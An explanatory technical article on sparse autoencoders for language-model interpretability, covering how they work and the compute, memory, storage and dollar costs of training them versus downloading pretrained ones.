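# The cost of training sparse autoencoders compared with loading pretrained ones

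## Sparse autoencoders and the two ways to get one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to study its internal workings. The language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers that mean little to a person. The SAE rewrites that list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, and many of those entries match something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher can train an SAE or download one that somebody else has trained. Both routes produce a file of weights, but they cost very different amounts.

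### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes vectors, called activations, at many points inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

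Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described all these parts as sharing one running vector per token, the residual stream. Each part reads its input from the stream and adds its output back. At any depth the stream therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to layer ℓ)

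Researchers most often train SAEs on the residual stream because later layers receive the results of earlier layers through this vector. They also train SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A single coordinate of an activation, or neuron, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so the simplest way to study an activation, checking which texts make each neuron large, often fails. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from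 it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features of the text than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. With more directions than dimensions, some must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. The network can tolerate this interference if most features are absent from most tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same hypothesis as Bricken and colleagues and also uses SAEs to look for these directions.

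Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. For instance, they appear when features have perfectly separate directions that do not line up with the neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to argue for defining superposition by directions rather than neurons. An SAE can find interpretable directions in this case too, so its usefulness does not depend on the hypothesis being true.

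### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector f(x), and the decoder turns f(x) back into an approximation of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the bias vectors b_enc and b_dec. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity. In the classic design it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f(x) is one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "latent" to distinguish the SAE's units from the features that the language model may or may not have. Many earlier papers use "feature" for both. Some of them also subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which only changes the encoder's bias, since W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc equals W_enc x plus a different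 constant.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy SAE with four latents and activations that have only two coordinates. A researcher has labelled the latents "French", with direction (1, 0), "date", with (0, 1), "computer code", with (−1, 0), and "question", with (0, −1). French and code share an axis, which does little harm as long as few tokens are both. The rows of W_enc are the same four vectors, every encoder bias is −1, and b_dec is zero.

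For a token with activation x = (4, 1), multiplying by W_enc gives (4, 1, −4, −1), and adding the biases gives (3, 0, −5, −2). ReLU leaves f(x) = (3, 0, 0, 0), so only the "French" latent is active. The decoder multiplies that latent's direction by 3 and returns x̂ = (3, 0). This reconstruction understates "French" by 1 and loses the "date" component of 1, for a squared error of 2.

Why accept an error at all? With four latents and two coordinates, there are endlessly many ways to build (4, 1) exactly. Latent values of (4, 1, 0, 0) do it, and so do (5, 2, 1, 1). Reconstruction alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. Training therefore adds a pressure towards few active latents. In the classic design it minimises

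L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. For the toy token the loss is 2 + 3λ. If every encoder bias were zero, the reconstruction would be perfect but two latents would be active, and the loss would be 5λ. When λ is above 1 the sparser of these two settings has the lower loss, and when λ is below 1 the exact one does. Nobody can read the right λ off the model beforehand, and this is one reason why people train several SAEs to get one they like.

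The decoder's columns must keep a fixed length under this loss. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every column to match. Other designs, such as TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, limit the active latents in different ways but keep the same general form of encoder and decoder.

### Measuring the result

The width of an SAE, or its dictionary size, is its number of latents. The toy has a width of 4.

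L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Suppose the toy example has a second token, a date inside some code, with activation (−2, 3). The same steps produce f(x) = (0, 2, 1, 0). This token has two active latents and the first had one, so L0 is 1.5 across the two tokens.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. The second token's reconstruction is (−1, 2), again with a squared error of 2, so the total squared error is 4. The mean of the two activations is (1, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 10 from it, for a total of 20. Explained variance is therefore 1 − 4/20, or 80%. Lieberum and colleagues report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, which would be 20% here.

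Both of these measures ignore what the language model does with its activations. Delta LM loss fills that gap. A researcher replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model is running, lets the later layers carry on from there, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. Suppose the model normally gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, which is a loss of 1 bit, and gives it 1/4 after the replacement, which is a loss of 2 bits. Delta LM loss is then 1 bit. (Papers usually use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

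A related score, loss recovered, compares this damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) defines it as (H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction and H₀ is the loss with zeros. If zeroing the activation in the example cuts the probability to 1/16, the loss is 4 bits and the SAE recovers (2 − 4)/(1 − 4), or two thirds.

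SAEs with similar explained variance can differ in delta LM loss. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the model's loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was roughly comparable across all three. They conjecture that a single attention or MLP layer contributes only a small share of the residual stream, so a large error in its output is still a small error in what later layers receive.

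### Training one

Training an SAE starts with choosing a language model, a place inside it and a body of text. SAELens, a widely used Python library for training and running SAEs, has settings for all three. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* guide also lists the width, the number of training tokens, the learning rate and whichever setting controls sparsity in the chosen design.

The researcher then runs the text through the language model and collects the activations at the chosen place. These can be used for training immediately or saved to disk first. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have similar activations, so it helps to mix activations from many documents in an activation buffer and draw training batches from it. Lieberum and colleagues left out padding and the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends, then shuffled the remaining activations in large buckets.

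Fitting the SAE is ordinary neural network training. The program encodes and decodes a batch, computes the loss, adjusts the SAE's weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats with the next batch. The language model does not change. During the run, the researcher watches L0, the reconstruction error, the explained variance and the number of dead latents (latents that have stopped firing). If these look bad, the researcher usually changes a setting and starts again.

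A sparse autoencoder's latents are numbered but unlabeled. To label one, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Karvonen and colleagues use a common automated version of this, in which a language model writes a description from such texts and then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the latent. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

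Important labels need stricter tests. Bricken and colleagues tested an "Arabic script" latent by checking whether it fired almost only on that script, whether it usually fired when the script was present, and whether switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. It passed, although other latents fired instead on some Arabic text. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one by one would not have revealed the latent.

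### Loading one

To load a pretrained SAE with SAELens, a user picks a release (a published collection) from the library's registry, which maps short names to downloadable SAEs, and then picks one SAE within that release. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, gives each one an identifier built from its model, layer, description and author, according to its *Sparse Autoencoder* documentation page. For example, GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB is Joseph Bloom's SAE for the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small.

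The library then downloads the weights and a settings file. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, released by dams2005, includes both for each SAE. It leaves out the optimiser state, the running record that a training program needs to resume exactly where it stopped, but people who only want to use the SAE don't need it.

Next the user runs the language model on the text of interest, captures the activations and passes them to the encoder. The activations have to come from the same place in the same model as those the SAE was trained on. It is easy to use the wrong layer by mistake, because the residual stream has the same length at every layer and the SAE accepts any vector of that length. The resulting latents are meaningless, but no error message appears. According to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, most SAEs take a model's raw activations as input, and the default loading function of TransformerLens,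 a companion library, alters these activations in a way that may break the SAE.

A quick way to check a pretrained autoencoder is to compute its L0 and reconstruction error on one's own text and compare them with any published values. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, for example, lists variance explained, L0, the share of latents still alive and the model's loss with reconstructed activations for each layer. Published labels, if they exist, also save the work of labelling the latents.

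### The kinds of cost

Training and loading differ in six kinds of cost.

| Cost | Training | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Running the language model over the training text and fitting the SAE | Running the language model and the SAE on the text under study |
| Memory | The language model, the SAE, its gradients and optimiser state, and the activation buffer | The language model and the SAE's weights |
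| Disk | Saved activations, if any, and snapshots of the SAE | The downloaded weights |
| Repeated runs | A sweep over sparsity, learning rate or width | No training runs, though a user may compare several published SAEs |
| Engineering time | Building the data pipeline, watching runs and fixing failures | Finding a suitable release and matching its model, place and preparation |
| Risk of a poor or unsuitable SAE | A finished run may have many dead latents, bad reconstructions or latents nobody can interpret | The published SAE may come from the wrong layer or kind of text, and may have flaws the user cannot repair |

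Repeated runs and engineering time are easy to leave out of a budget because the price of a single successful run doesn't include them. Barez and colleagues list researcher time and slower iteration among the practical burdens of mechanistic work in general. Lieberum and colleagues say SAEs are more expensive and harder to train than older techniques such as probes, which are small classifiers that test whether an activation contains particular information.

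The risk of ending up with a poor SAE is the hardest part of the comparison to estimate, because a poor SAE can score well on the usual measures. Karvonen and colleagues trained and scored many SAEs of different designs, and found that better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying experiment, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Good scores therefore don't guarantee a good SAE, whether a newcomer trains it or downloads it, although a widely used SAE has at least had other people looking for its faults.

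## What one training run costs in compute and memory

A training run uses compute and memory mainly to run the language model, which produces activations, and to adjust the SAE's weights to fit them. A researcher can estimate how much of each it will use in advance from the size of the language model, the length d of its activations, the number M of latents and the number of training tokens.

### Operations per token

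The encoder and decoder matrices each have dM entries and the biases add only M + d, so an SAE has about 2dM parameters. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per matrix entry, so encoding a token takes 2dM operations and decoding it takes another 2dM.

Training also has to work out how the loss would change with each weight. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, a ratio that *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also uses in its accounting. The total is

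4dM + 8dM = 12dM operations per token

or six operations per parameter. This is a slight overestimate. The factor of two allows for passing gradients back to the input of each matrix, but the encoder's input is a fixed activation that needs no gradient, so a stricter count gives 10dM.

Both counts are for a dense step, which multiplies by each full matrix even though most latents are zero. Some designs avoid part of this work. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the latents among several small "experts" and sends each activation to only one of them. At equal width, these SAEs took fewer operations than TopK SAEs but reconstructed activations slightly less accurately.

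The language model takes less compute per parameter than the SAE because its weights don't change. It only needs a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter, and the program can stop at the layer whose activations the SAE is trained on.

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, is a common test case. Its activations have length 2,304, and each of its 26 layers has about 78 million parameters, 14 million in attention and 64 million in the MLP. Layer numbers start at zero, so producing the output of layer 12 means running 13 layers, with 1.01 billion parameters in total. That takes about 2.02 billion operations per token. (Comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers adds a few percent for texts of about a thousand tokens.)

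An SAE with 16,384 latents has 75.5 million parameters here, and training it takes 12 × 2,304 × 16,384 = 453 million operations per token. Running the language model takes about 4.5 times as many, or 82% of the combined total.

The SAE's share grows with its width. The two costs are equal when

12 × 2,304 × M = 2.02 billion

which gives M ≈ 73,000. If the SAE reads the residual stream just before layer 12 instead of just after it, the model runs one layer fewer and the answer is about 68,000. The stricter count of 10dM raises these figures to 88,000 and 81,000. A program that carelessly runs all 26 layers and the output layer for every token pushes the crossover to about 190,000.

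In reported training runs, running the language model takes most of the time at ordinary SAE widths. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, retrained published SAEs with up to 65,536 latents and found that producing activations took most of the time in each step. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on artificial vectors that needed no language model. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, training on 300 million Gemma tokens took about three hours, while training on 200 million artificial vectors took 20 to 30 minutes. Chanin attributes the difference to not having to run a language model, although the SAEs for artificial vectors were also eight times narrower.

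Papers that compare SAE designs often leave out the compute for the language model's forward pass. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, excludes it because it is the same for every method. That is reasonable for choosing between designs, but a compute budget based on such figures would cover less than a fifth of the operations in the 16,384-latent example.

### Memory

Researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter: one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Adam uses both to decide how far to move the parameter at each step. In full precision (fp32), each number takes four bytes, so each parameter needs

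4 (weight) + 4 (gradient) + 8 (two averages) = 16 bytes

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) still kept the weights and Adam's moving averages in full precision (fp32) for SAEs with 65,536 latents, but it stored the activations in 16 bits.

The 16,384-latent SAE needs 1.2 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Gemma-2-2B takes about 5.2 GB in 16-bit precision, so both fit on a 24 GB consumer GPU.

An SAE with 1,048,576 latents has 4.83 billion parameters. Its weights, gradients and optimizer averages need 77.3 GB, or 72.0 GiB in the binary units that GPU software reports. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, found 79.18 GiB usable on an 80 GB H100. That would leave only about 7 GiB for the computation. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the array of latent values alone takes 4,096 × 1,048,576 × 4 bytes, or 16 GiB, so a batch of that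 size would not fit even with the language model on another GPU.

A training step also needs several arrays of this size, for the latents before and after the sparsity rule and for their gradients. At 262,144 latents the 16-byte formula gives 18.0 GiB, but Goodfire measured a peak of 49.57 GiB. The difference is almost eight times the size of one latent array. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and at large widths the batch size can affect memory as much as the number of parameters does.

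The table gives the estimates for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in full precision, with 4,096 tokens per batch.

| Latents | SAE operations per token | Language model's share of operations | Weights, gradients and Adam averages | One array of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.45 billion | 82% | 1.1 GiB | 0.25 GiB |
| 65,536 | 1.8 billion | 53% | 4.5 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 262,144 | 7.2 billion | 22% | 18 GiB | 4 GiB |
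| 1,048,576 | 29 billion | 7% | 72 GiB | 16 GiB |

### What researchers report

SAEBench's lead author, Adam Karvonen, estimates that training six SAEs of width 16K on 200 million Gemma-2-2B tokens takes about six hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, and costs about $1.20, including generating the activations. That is about 20 cents per SAE, one of the lowest published prices.

Other projects report anything from a few minutes to several hundred GPU-hours. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 30 SAEs on each of three language models, with five designs at six sparsity levels. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used short runs to test a new constraint on the encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B. The runs in the table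 that used the most compute come from *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which used SAEs to choose training data for language models.

| Source | Language model | Latents | Training data | Reported time | GPU-hours per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brzozowski and Chung | Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B | 4K to 65K | 50M tokens | 13 minutes on an H100 | 0.2 |
| Karvonen | Gemma-2-2B | 16K | 200M tokens | 6 hours on an RTX 3090 for 6 SAEs | 1 |
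| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 500M tokens | 17 hours on two A800s for 30 SAEs | 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 16,384 | 500M tokens | 37 hours on two A800s for 30 SAEs | 2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 500M tokens | 60 hours on two A800s for 30 SAEs | 4 |
| Chanin | Gemma-2-2B | 32,768 | 300M tokens | 3 hours on an H100 | 3 |
| Chanin | Gemma-2-2B | 32,768 | 1.5B tokens | 12 hours on an H100 | 12 |
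| Cui and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 24,576 | – | 24 hours on an A100 | 24 |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen3-1.7B | 131,072 | 80 GB of text | 29 hours on four A100s | 116 |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 98,304 | 80 GB of text | 44 hours on eight A100s | 352 |

Much of the variation in cost comes from the number of training tokens. Chanin's longer runs used five times as many tokens as the shorter ones and took four times as long. Early projects used far less data. Huben and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activations, for one to three passes, in under an hour on one A40. Tens of millions of tokens can still be enough for a small model, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, but the company collected activations for 3 billion tokens for its first analysis of Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open model.

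Training time also depends on the size of the language model. Wang and colleagues used the same SAE width and number of tokens for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and training took 3.5 times as long on the larger model. By the formulas above, the language model's compute per token rises by a factor of 4.1 and the SAE's by 1.6, so the measured increase lies between them. Training on Qwen-2.5-3B took more than twice as long as on Gemma-2-2B, although the formulas predict an increase of less than 40%.

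Training several SAEs on the same activations saves a lot of compute, because the language model runs only once for all of them. In Karvonen's example, six SAEs share the language model's 2.02 billion operations per token, so each SAE takes 2.02/6 + 0.45 = 0.79 billion. Training one alone would take 2.48 billion, about three times as many.

Wang and colleagues almost certainly shared activations between SAEs as well. Thirty separate runs on Gemma-2-2B would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Two A800s, each with a theoretical maximum of 312 trillion operations per second, could do at most 3.8 × 10¹⁹ in 17 hours, and real training rarely gets near that maximum. The reported peak memory of 20 GB suggests that they trained the SAEs in groups, since thirty at once would need 36 GB for weights, gradients and averages alone. Training only one SAE would therefore probably take more than a thirtieth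 of the compute used for the whole set.

The SAEs in *Teach the Way It Thinks* had 64 times as many latents as the activations had coordinates, and this width accounts for part of the compute used to train them. Width can't explain the difference between the two runs, though. The SAE for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used three times as many GPU-hours as the other, even though it was narrower and was trained on shorter activation vectors from the same text, so its training step should have taken about 56% as many operations per token.

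Running time can depend more on software and hardware efficiency than on the number of operations. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, each taking a billion tokens and 20 hours on an A100. GPT-2 Small is about the same size as Pythia-160M and has activations of the same length, so a run of roughly a billion tokens would account for the 24 hours that Cui and colleagues report. But according to the formulas, a billion-token run takes at most 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which an A100 running at a fifth of its maximum speed could finish in under two hours.

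*Training a Sparse Autoencoder in < 30 minutes on 16GB of VRAM* reports a faster run, which trained a Switch SAE of the same width on 300 million GPT-2 Small activations in 26 minutes. That time excludes producing the activations, which the author had already saved.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. For an A100, Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists a price of $1.35 an hour at one rental company. At $2.74 and $1.35 an hour, Brzozowski and Chung's 13-minute run cost about 60 cents, Chanin's runs cost $8 and $33, Cui and colleagues' 24-hour run cost $32, and the 352-hour run cost about $475. *SAEPO* (2026) reports a mid-range figure of 8.1 GPU-hours for one SAE on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The same SAE was then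 reused for training on both mathematics and code.

These prices exclude sweeps, failed runs and testing. Four of the SAEBench evaluations that Chanin ran took 20 to 40 minutes each on an H100, so running all four on one SAE takes 80 to 160 minutes, close to the three hours needed for one of the shorter training runs. Chanin also tested many snapshots from each run, which took 500 to 650 H100-hours, compared with 84 for training the SAEs.

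### Saving memory with fewer bits

If memory limits an SAE's width, a researcher can store some numbers in fewer bits. Goodfire tested using fewer bits for the weights, the matrix multiplications and Adam's running averages (the optimiser state). The main experiment compared eleven recipes on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each BatchTopK SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens.

The most revealing test used the first position of each text, which Goodfire had left out of training. Gemma's activation vectors there are about 13.7 times as long as those at ordinary tokens. The table gives each SAE's reconstruction error at those first positions, divided by the error of the full-precision SAE. In the recipe names, bf16 and fp8 are 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats, and int8 and int4 are 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats.

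| Recipe | Relative error | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| fp8 multiplication, one scale per matrix | 0.984 | 1 |
| bf16 weights, fp32 optimiser state | 0.990 | 1 |
| Full precision | 1.000 | 3 |
| fp8 multiplication, one scale per row | 1.033 | 1 |
| fp8 multiplication, one scale per row, more precise gradient | 1.050 | 1 |
| bf16 weights, bf16 optimiser state | 1.220 | 1 |
| bf16 weights, int8 optimiser state, stochastic rounding | 2.104 | 3 |
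| bf16 weights, int8 optimiser state | 23.46 | 3 |
| bf16 weights, int4 optimiser state | 24.41 | 3 |
| fp8 multiplication, one scale per row, int8 optimiser state | 30.91 | 3 |
| bf16 weights, fp8 optimiser state | 65.68 | 3 |

Using fewer bits for the weights and multiplications had almost no effect on the error, and 16-bit optimiser state increased it only slightly. With 8-bit optimiser state, the error increased by a factor of more than 20.

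The likely cause is rounding. Adam's averages change slowly. With Goodfire's settings, each new average of the squared gradient is 99.9% the old one. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible levels, so many changes are smaller than the gap between two levels. Suppose an average is at level 100 and should rise by 0.3 of a level. Ordinary rounding puts it back at 100, and if this happens at every step, the average never moves. Stochastic rounding moves it to 101 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it at 100, so the expected change is correct. Switching to stochastic rounding cut the relative error from 23.46 to 2.10, used no extra memory, and made each step about 1.6% slower in the widest SAE.

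Large activations expose the damage because an error in a weight has a bigger effect when it is multiplied by a bigger number. Goodfire also tested another group of tokens left out of training, whose activations were smaller than usual. Every recipe stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error on these tokens, so unfamiliarity alone did not explain the larger errors. Activation size doesn't fully explain them either. In Qwen2.5-3B, the first position has activations 55 times as long as usual, but int8 state raised the error there by a factor of only 5.6.

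The usual benchmarks did not reveal the problem at the first position. That position makes up only about one token in a thousand, so even a large failure there hardly affects an average. Goodfire trained small classifiers on the latents for 113 tasks and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Int8 state lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the spread between full-precision runs with different random seeds. Int4 state did measurable harm on both models.

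Anyone who replaces activations with reconstructions at every position will encounter this problem at the start of every text, though someone who looks only at ordinary tokens may never notice it.

Goodfire found a different failure in JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent. With the same data and sparsity setting, L0 was 17 in full precision, 70 with int8 state, and 86 with int8 state and stochastic rounding. The problem did not show up in the training loss. In a shorter test, the thresholds moved about 13 times less per step with int8 state because rounding erased most of their updates. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone lowered L0 from 331 to 27, close to the 20 reached with full precision throughout. This explanation is based on one random seed.

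At 262,144 latents, bf16 weights with int8 state cut peak memory from 49.57 to 22.46 GiB and made each step 1.41 times as fast. At first, none of the eleven recipes allowed a wider SAE than full precision did, because Goodfire had kept a few small quantities in fp32 for safety. Whenever one of them was combined with the large latent array, the software converted the whole array to fp32. Fixing this halved the peak memory.

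In these timings, a step with int8 state took 0.127 seconds at 262,144 latents, 0.255 at twice that width and 0.384 at three times, rising in proportion to width as 12dM predicts. Scaling the full-precision time down to 32,768 latents gives about 0.022 seconds per step. Chanin's 12-hour runs at that width averaged 0.118 seconds per step on the same kind of GPU, so fitting the SAE took roughly a fifth of the time, compared with the 31% that the operation counts predict. The language model and data handling took the rest, so fitting the SAE probably takes as long as they do only at widths well above 70,000 latents.

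To reach a million latents, Goodfire also stopped storing the large latent arrays and instead recomputed them in blocks of 65,536 latents during the backward pass. At 524,288 latents, this cut memory by about half and made each step take 1.39 times as long. Recomputation alone let a full-precision SAE reach 524,288 latents on one H100, and storing the optimizer state in int8 doubled that to 1,048,576. Using int4 would have saved no more memory, because the software expanded both averages to fp32 during each update, raising peak memory to 77.25 GiB.

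With Gemma-2-2B on the same H100, the million-latent SAE peaked at 56.50 GiB and took 0.78 seconds per step. Goodfire ran it for only 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens, and did not measure its quality. The narrower SAEs give some reason for caution, because with int8 state and 524,288 latents, the error at the first position was 270 to 5,508 times the same SAE's error on ordinary tokens. Training the million-latent SAE on 500 million tokens at the same speed would take about 27 hours and cost about $73.

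## Storing activations: streaming, caching and replaying a buffer

At ordinary SAE widths, running the language model takes most of the compute in a training run. The model produces the same activations every time it reads the same text, so a researcher who trains several SAEs can store the activations instead of rerunning the model. This takes a lot of disk space, because a token that needs only a few bytes as text needs thousands for its activation at one layer of a mid-sized model.

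Researchers supply activations to an SAE in three ways. In streaming, the program computes activations during training and discards them after use. In caching, it saves one activation for every training token before training starts. In replay, it saves a smaller set and trains on it many times.

### How much space activations take

An activation consists of d numbers, so a set of saved activations takes

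tokens × d × bytes per number

Each residual stream activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take 8,192 bytes in 16-bit precision. For a single layer, caching 640 million tokens takes 5.2 TB, while a replay buffer of 40 million tokens takes 0.33 TB. Caching the 640 million tokens at all 32 layers would take 168 TB.

The table compares the three methods for SAEs that each train on 640 million tokens.

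| Method | Disk space | Tokens run through Llama for one SAE | Tokens run through Llama for ten SAEs, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | None | 640M | 6.4B |
| Caching | 5.2 TB | 640M | 640M |
| Replay with a 40M buffer | 0.33 TB | 40M | 40M |

### Why activations need shuffling

Each training batch should resemble the whole body of text, but batches in document order would not. If texts are 1,024 tokens long, a batch of 4,096 consecutive tokens comes from only four texts, so each training step would fit the SAE to a different set of four subjects.

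A perfect shuffle requires saving every activation first, which streaming is meant to avoid. An activation buffer, refilled during training, gives an approximate shuffle. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a buffer of a million tokens and describes the result as reasonably uniform. With texts of 1,024 tokens, this buffer holds about 980 texts, and a random batch of 4,096 tokens includes tokens from about 960 of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the buffer would take 8.2 GB, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory.

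Google DeepMind saved all the activations for Gemma Scope, its 2024 suite of SAEs, but shuffled them in groups of about a million rather than all together. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, though they did not check this systematically. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues kept the same method for the successor suite, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

### Streaming

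Streaming needs no disk space for activations, and a researcher can change the layer, model or text without discarding saved data. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* documents a training library that only streams activations. This lets it handle very large models and datasets, but trying new settings takes longer because the language model has to run again each time. The model also occupies GPU memory throughout training.

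Training several SAEs at once avoids running the model separately for each one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* trained the SAEs for all its chosen layers of a model together, and the whole project took 185 hours on B200s, a recent type of data-centre GPU. EleutherAI lets users put the SAEs for different layers on different GPUs. Its example command uses each pass through Llama 3 8B to train 16 SAEs, one for every second layer, on eight GPUs with at most 48 GB of memory on each.

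Streaming works well for a sweep only if the researcher knows all the settings in advance, because runs cannot share a pass through the model when each one's settings depend on the result of the last.

### Caching and its break-even point

SAELens also streams activations by default, but it includes a separate program, CacheActivationsRunner, that saves them. The researcher gives this program the same model, layer and text settings as the planned training run, then points the training program to the saved files. The program can also upload the files to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. SAELens recommends caching for experiments with training settings and warns that the files may be too large to store. (The library's "streaming" option is a different thing. It downloads the text gradually and has no effect on whether activations are saved.)

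A cache also makes it easy to train different designs on identical data. *Beyond Token Scale* saved activations for a billion tokens from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and used them to train five families of SAE. By the formula above, storing that many activations would take 8.2 TB.

Whether caching saves money depends on the price of storage, the number of runs and the time between them. Suppose a researcher trains n SAEs one after another on N tokens each. Let g be the cost of generating one activation, s its size in bytes, p the price of storing a byte for a day, and T the number of days. Regenerating the activations for every run costs nNg. Storing them costs Ng + NspT. Storing is cheaper when

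(n − 1)g > spT

The number of tokens cancels out because both costs are proportional to it.

Generating a layer-15 activation in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 7 billion operations. An A100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would need ten hours to generate activations for 640 million tokens, which costs about $13 at $1.35 an hour. Amazon's S3 cloud storage cost about $0.79 per terabyte per day when a developer used it for the 26-minute GPT-2 Small run, so storing the 5.2 TB of activations would cost about $4.10 a day. Regenerating them once therefore costs as much as storing them for a little over three days. Caching saves about $90 for a researcher who finishes ten runs in a week, but loses more than $200 if the cache is kept for two months to do a single extra run.

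Storing activations makes more sense for larger models, because the compute needed to produce an activation grows faster than its length. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that 3 billion single-layer activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking took up 33 TB after compression. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could produce them all in six hours. That is about 480 GPU-hours, or $1,300 at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour. Storing the activations on S3 for about 50 days would cost the same.

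Goodfire also had to modify the software that ran the model. The modified software first copies activations to spare GPU memory, then moves them to main memory and disk while the model processes the next text. A simpler approach on the same machines would have taken nearly a week.

Saving money is a poor reason to cache activations from a model as small as GPT-2 Small, because they are so cheap to generate. The developer of the 26-minute run stored activations for 678 million tokens, about 2.1 TB. An A100 running at a tenth of its maximum speed could regenerate them for about a dollar, less than the cost of storing them for a day. The cache was useful because it let other people train on a small GPU without loading a language model.

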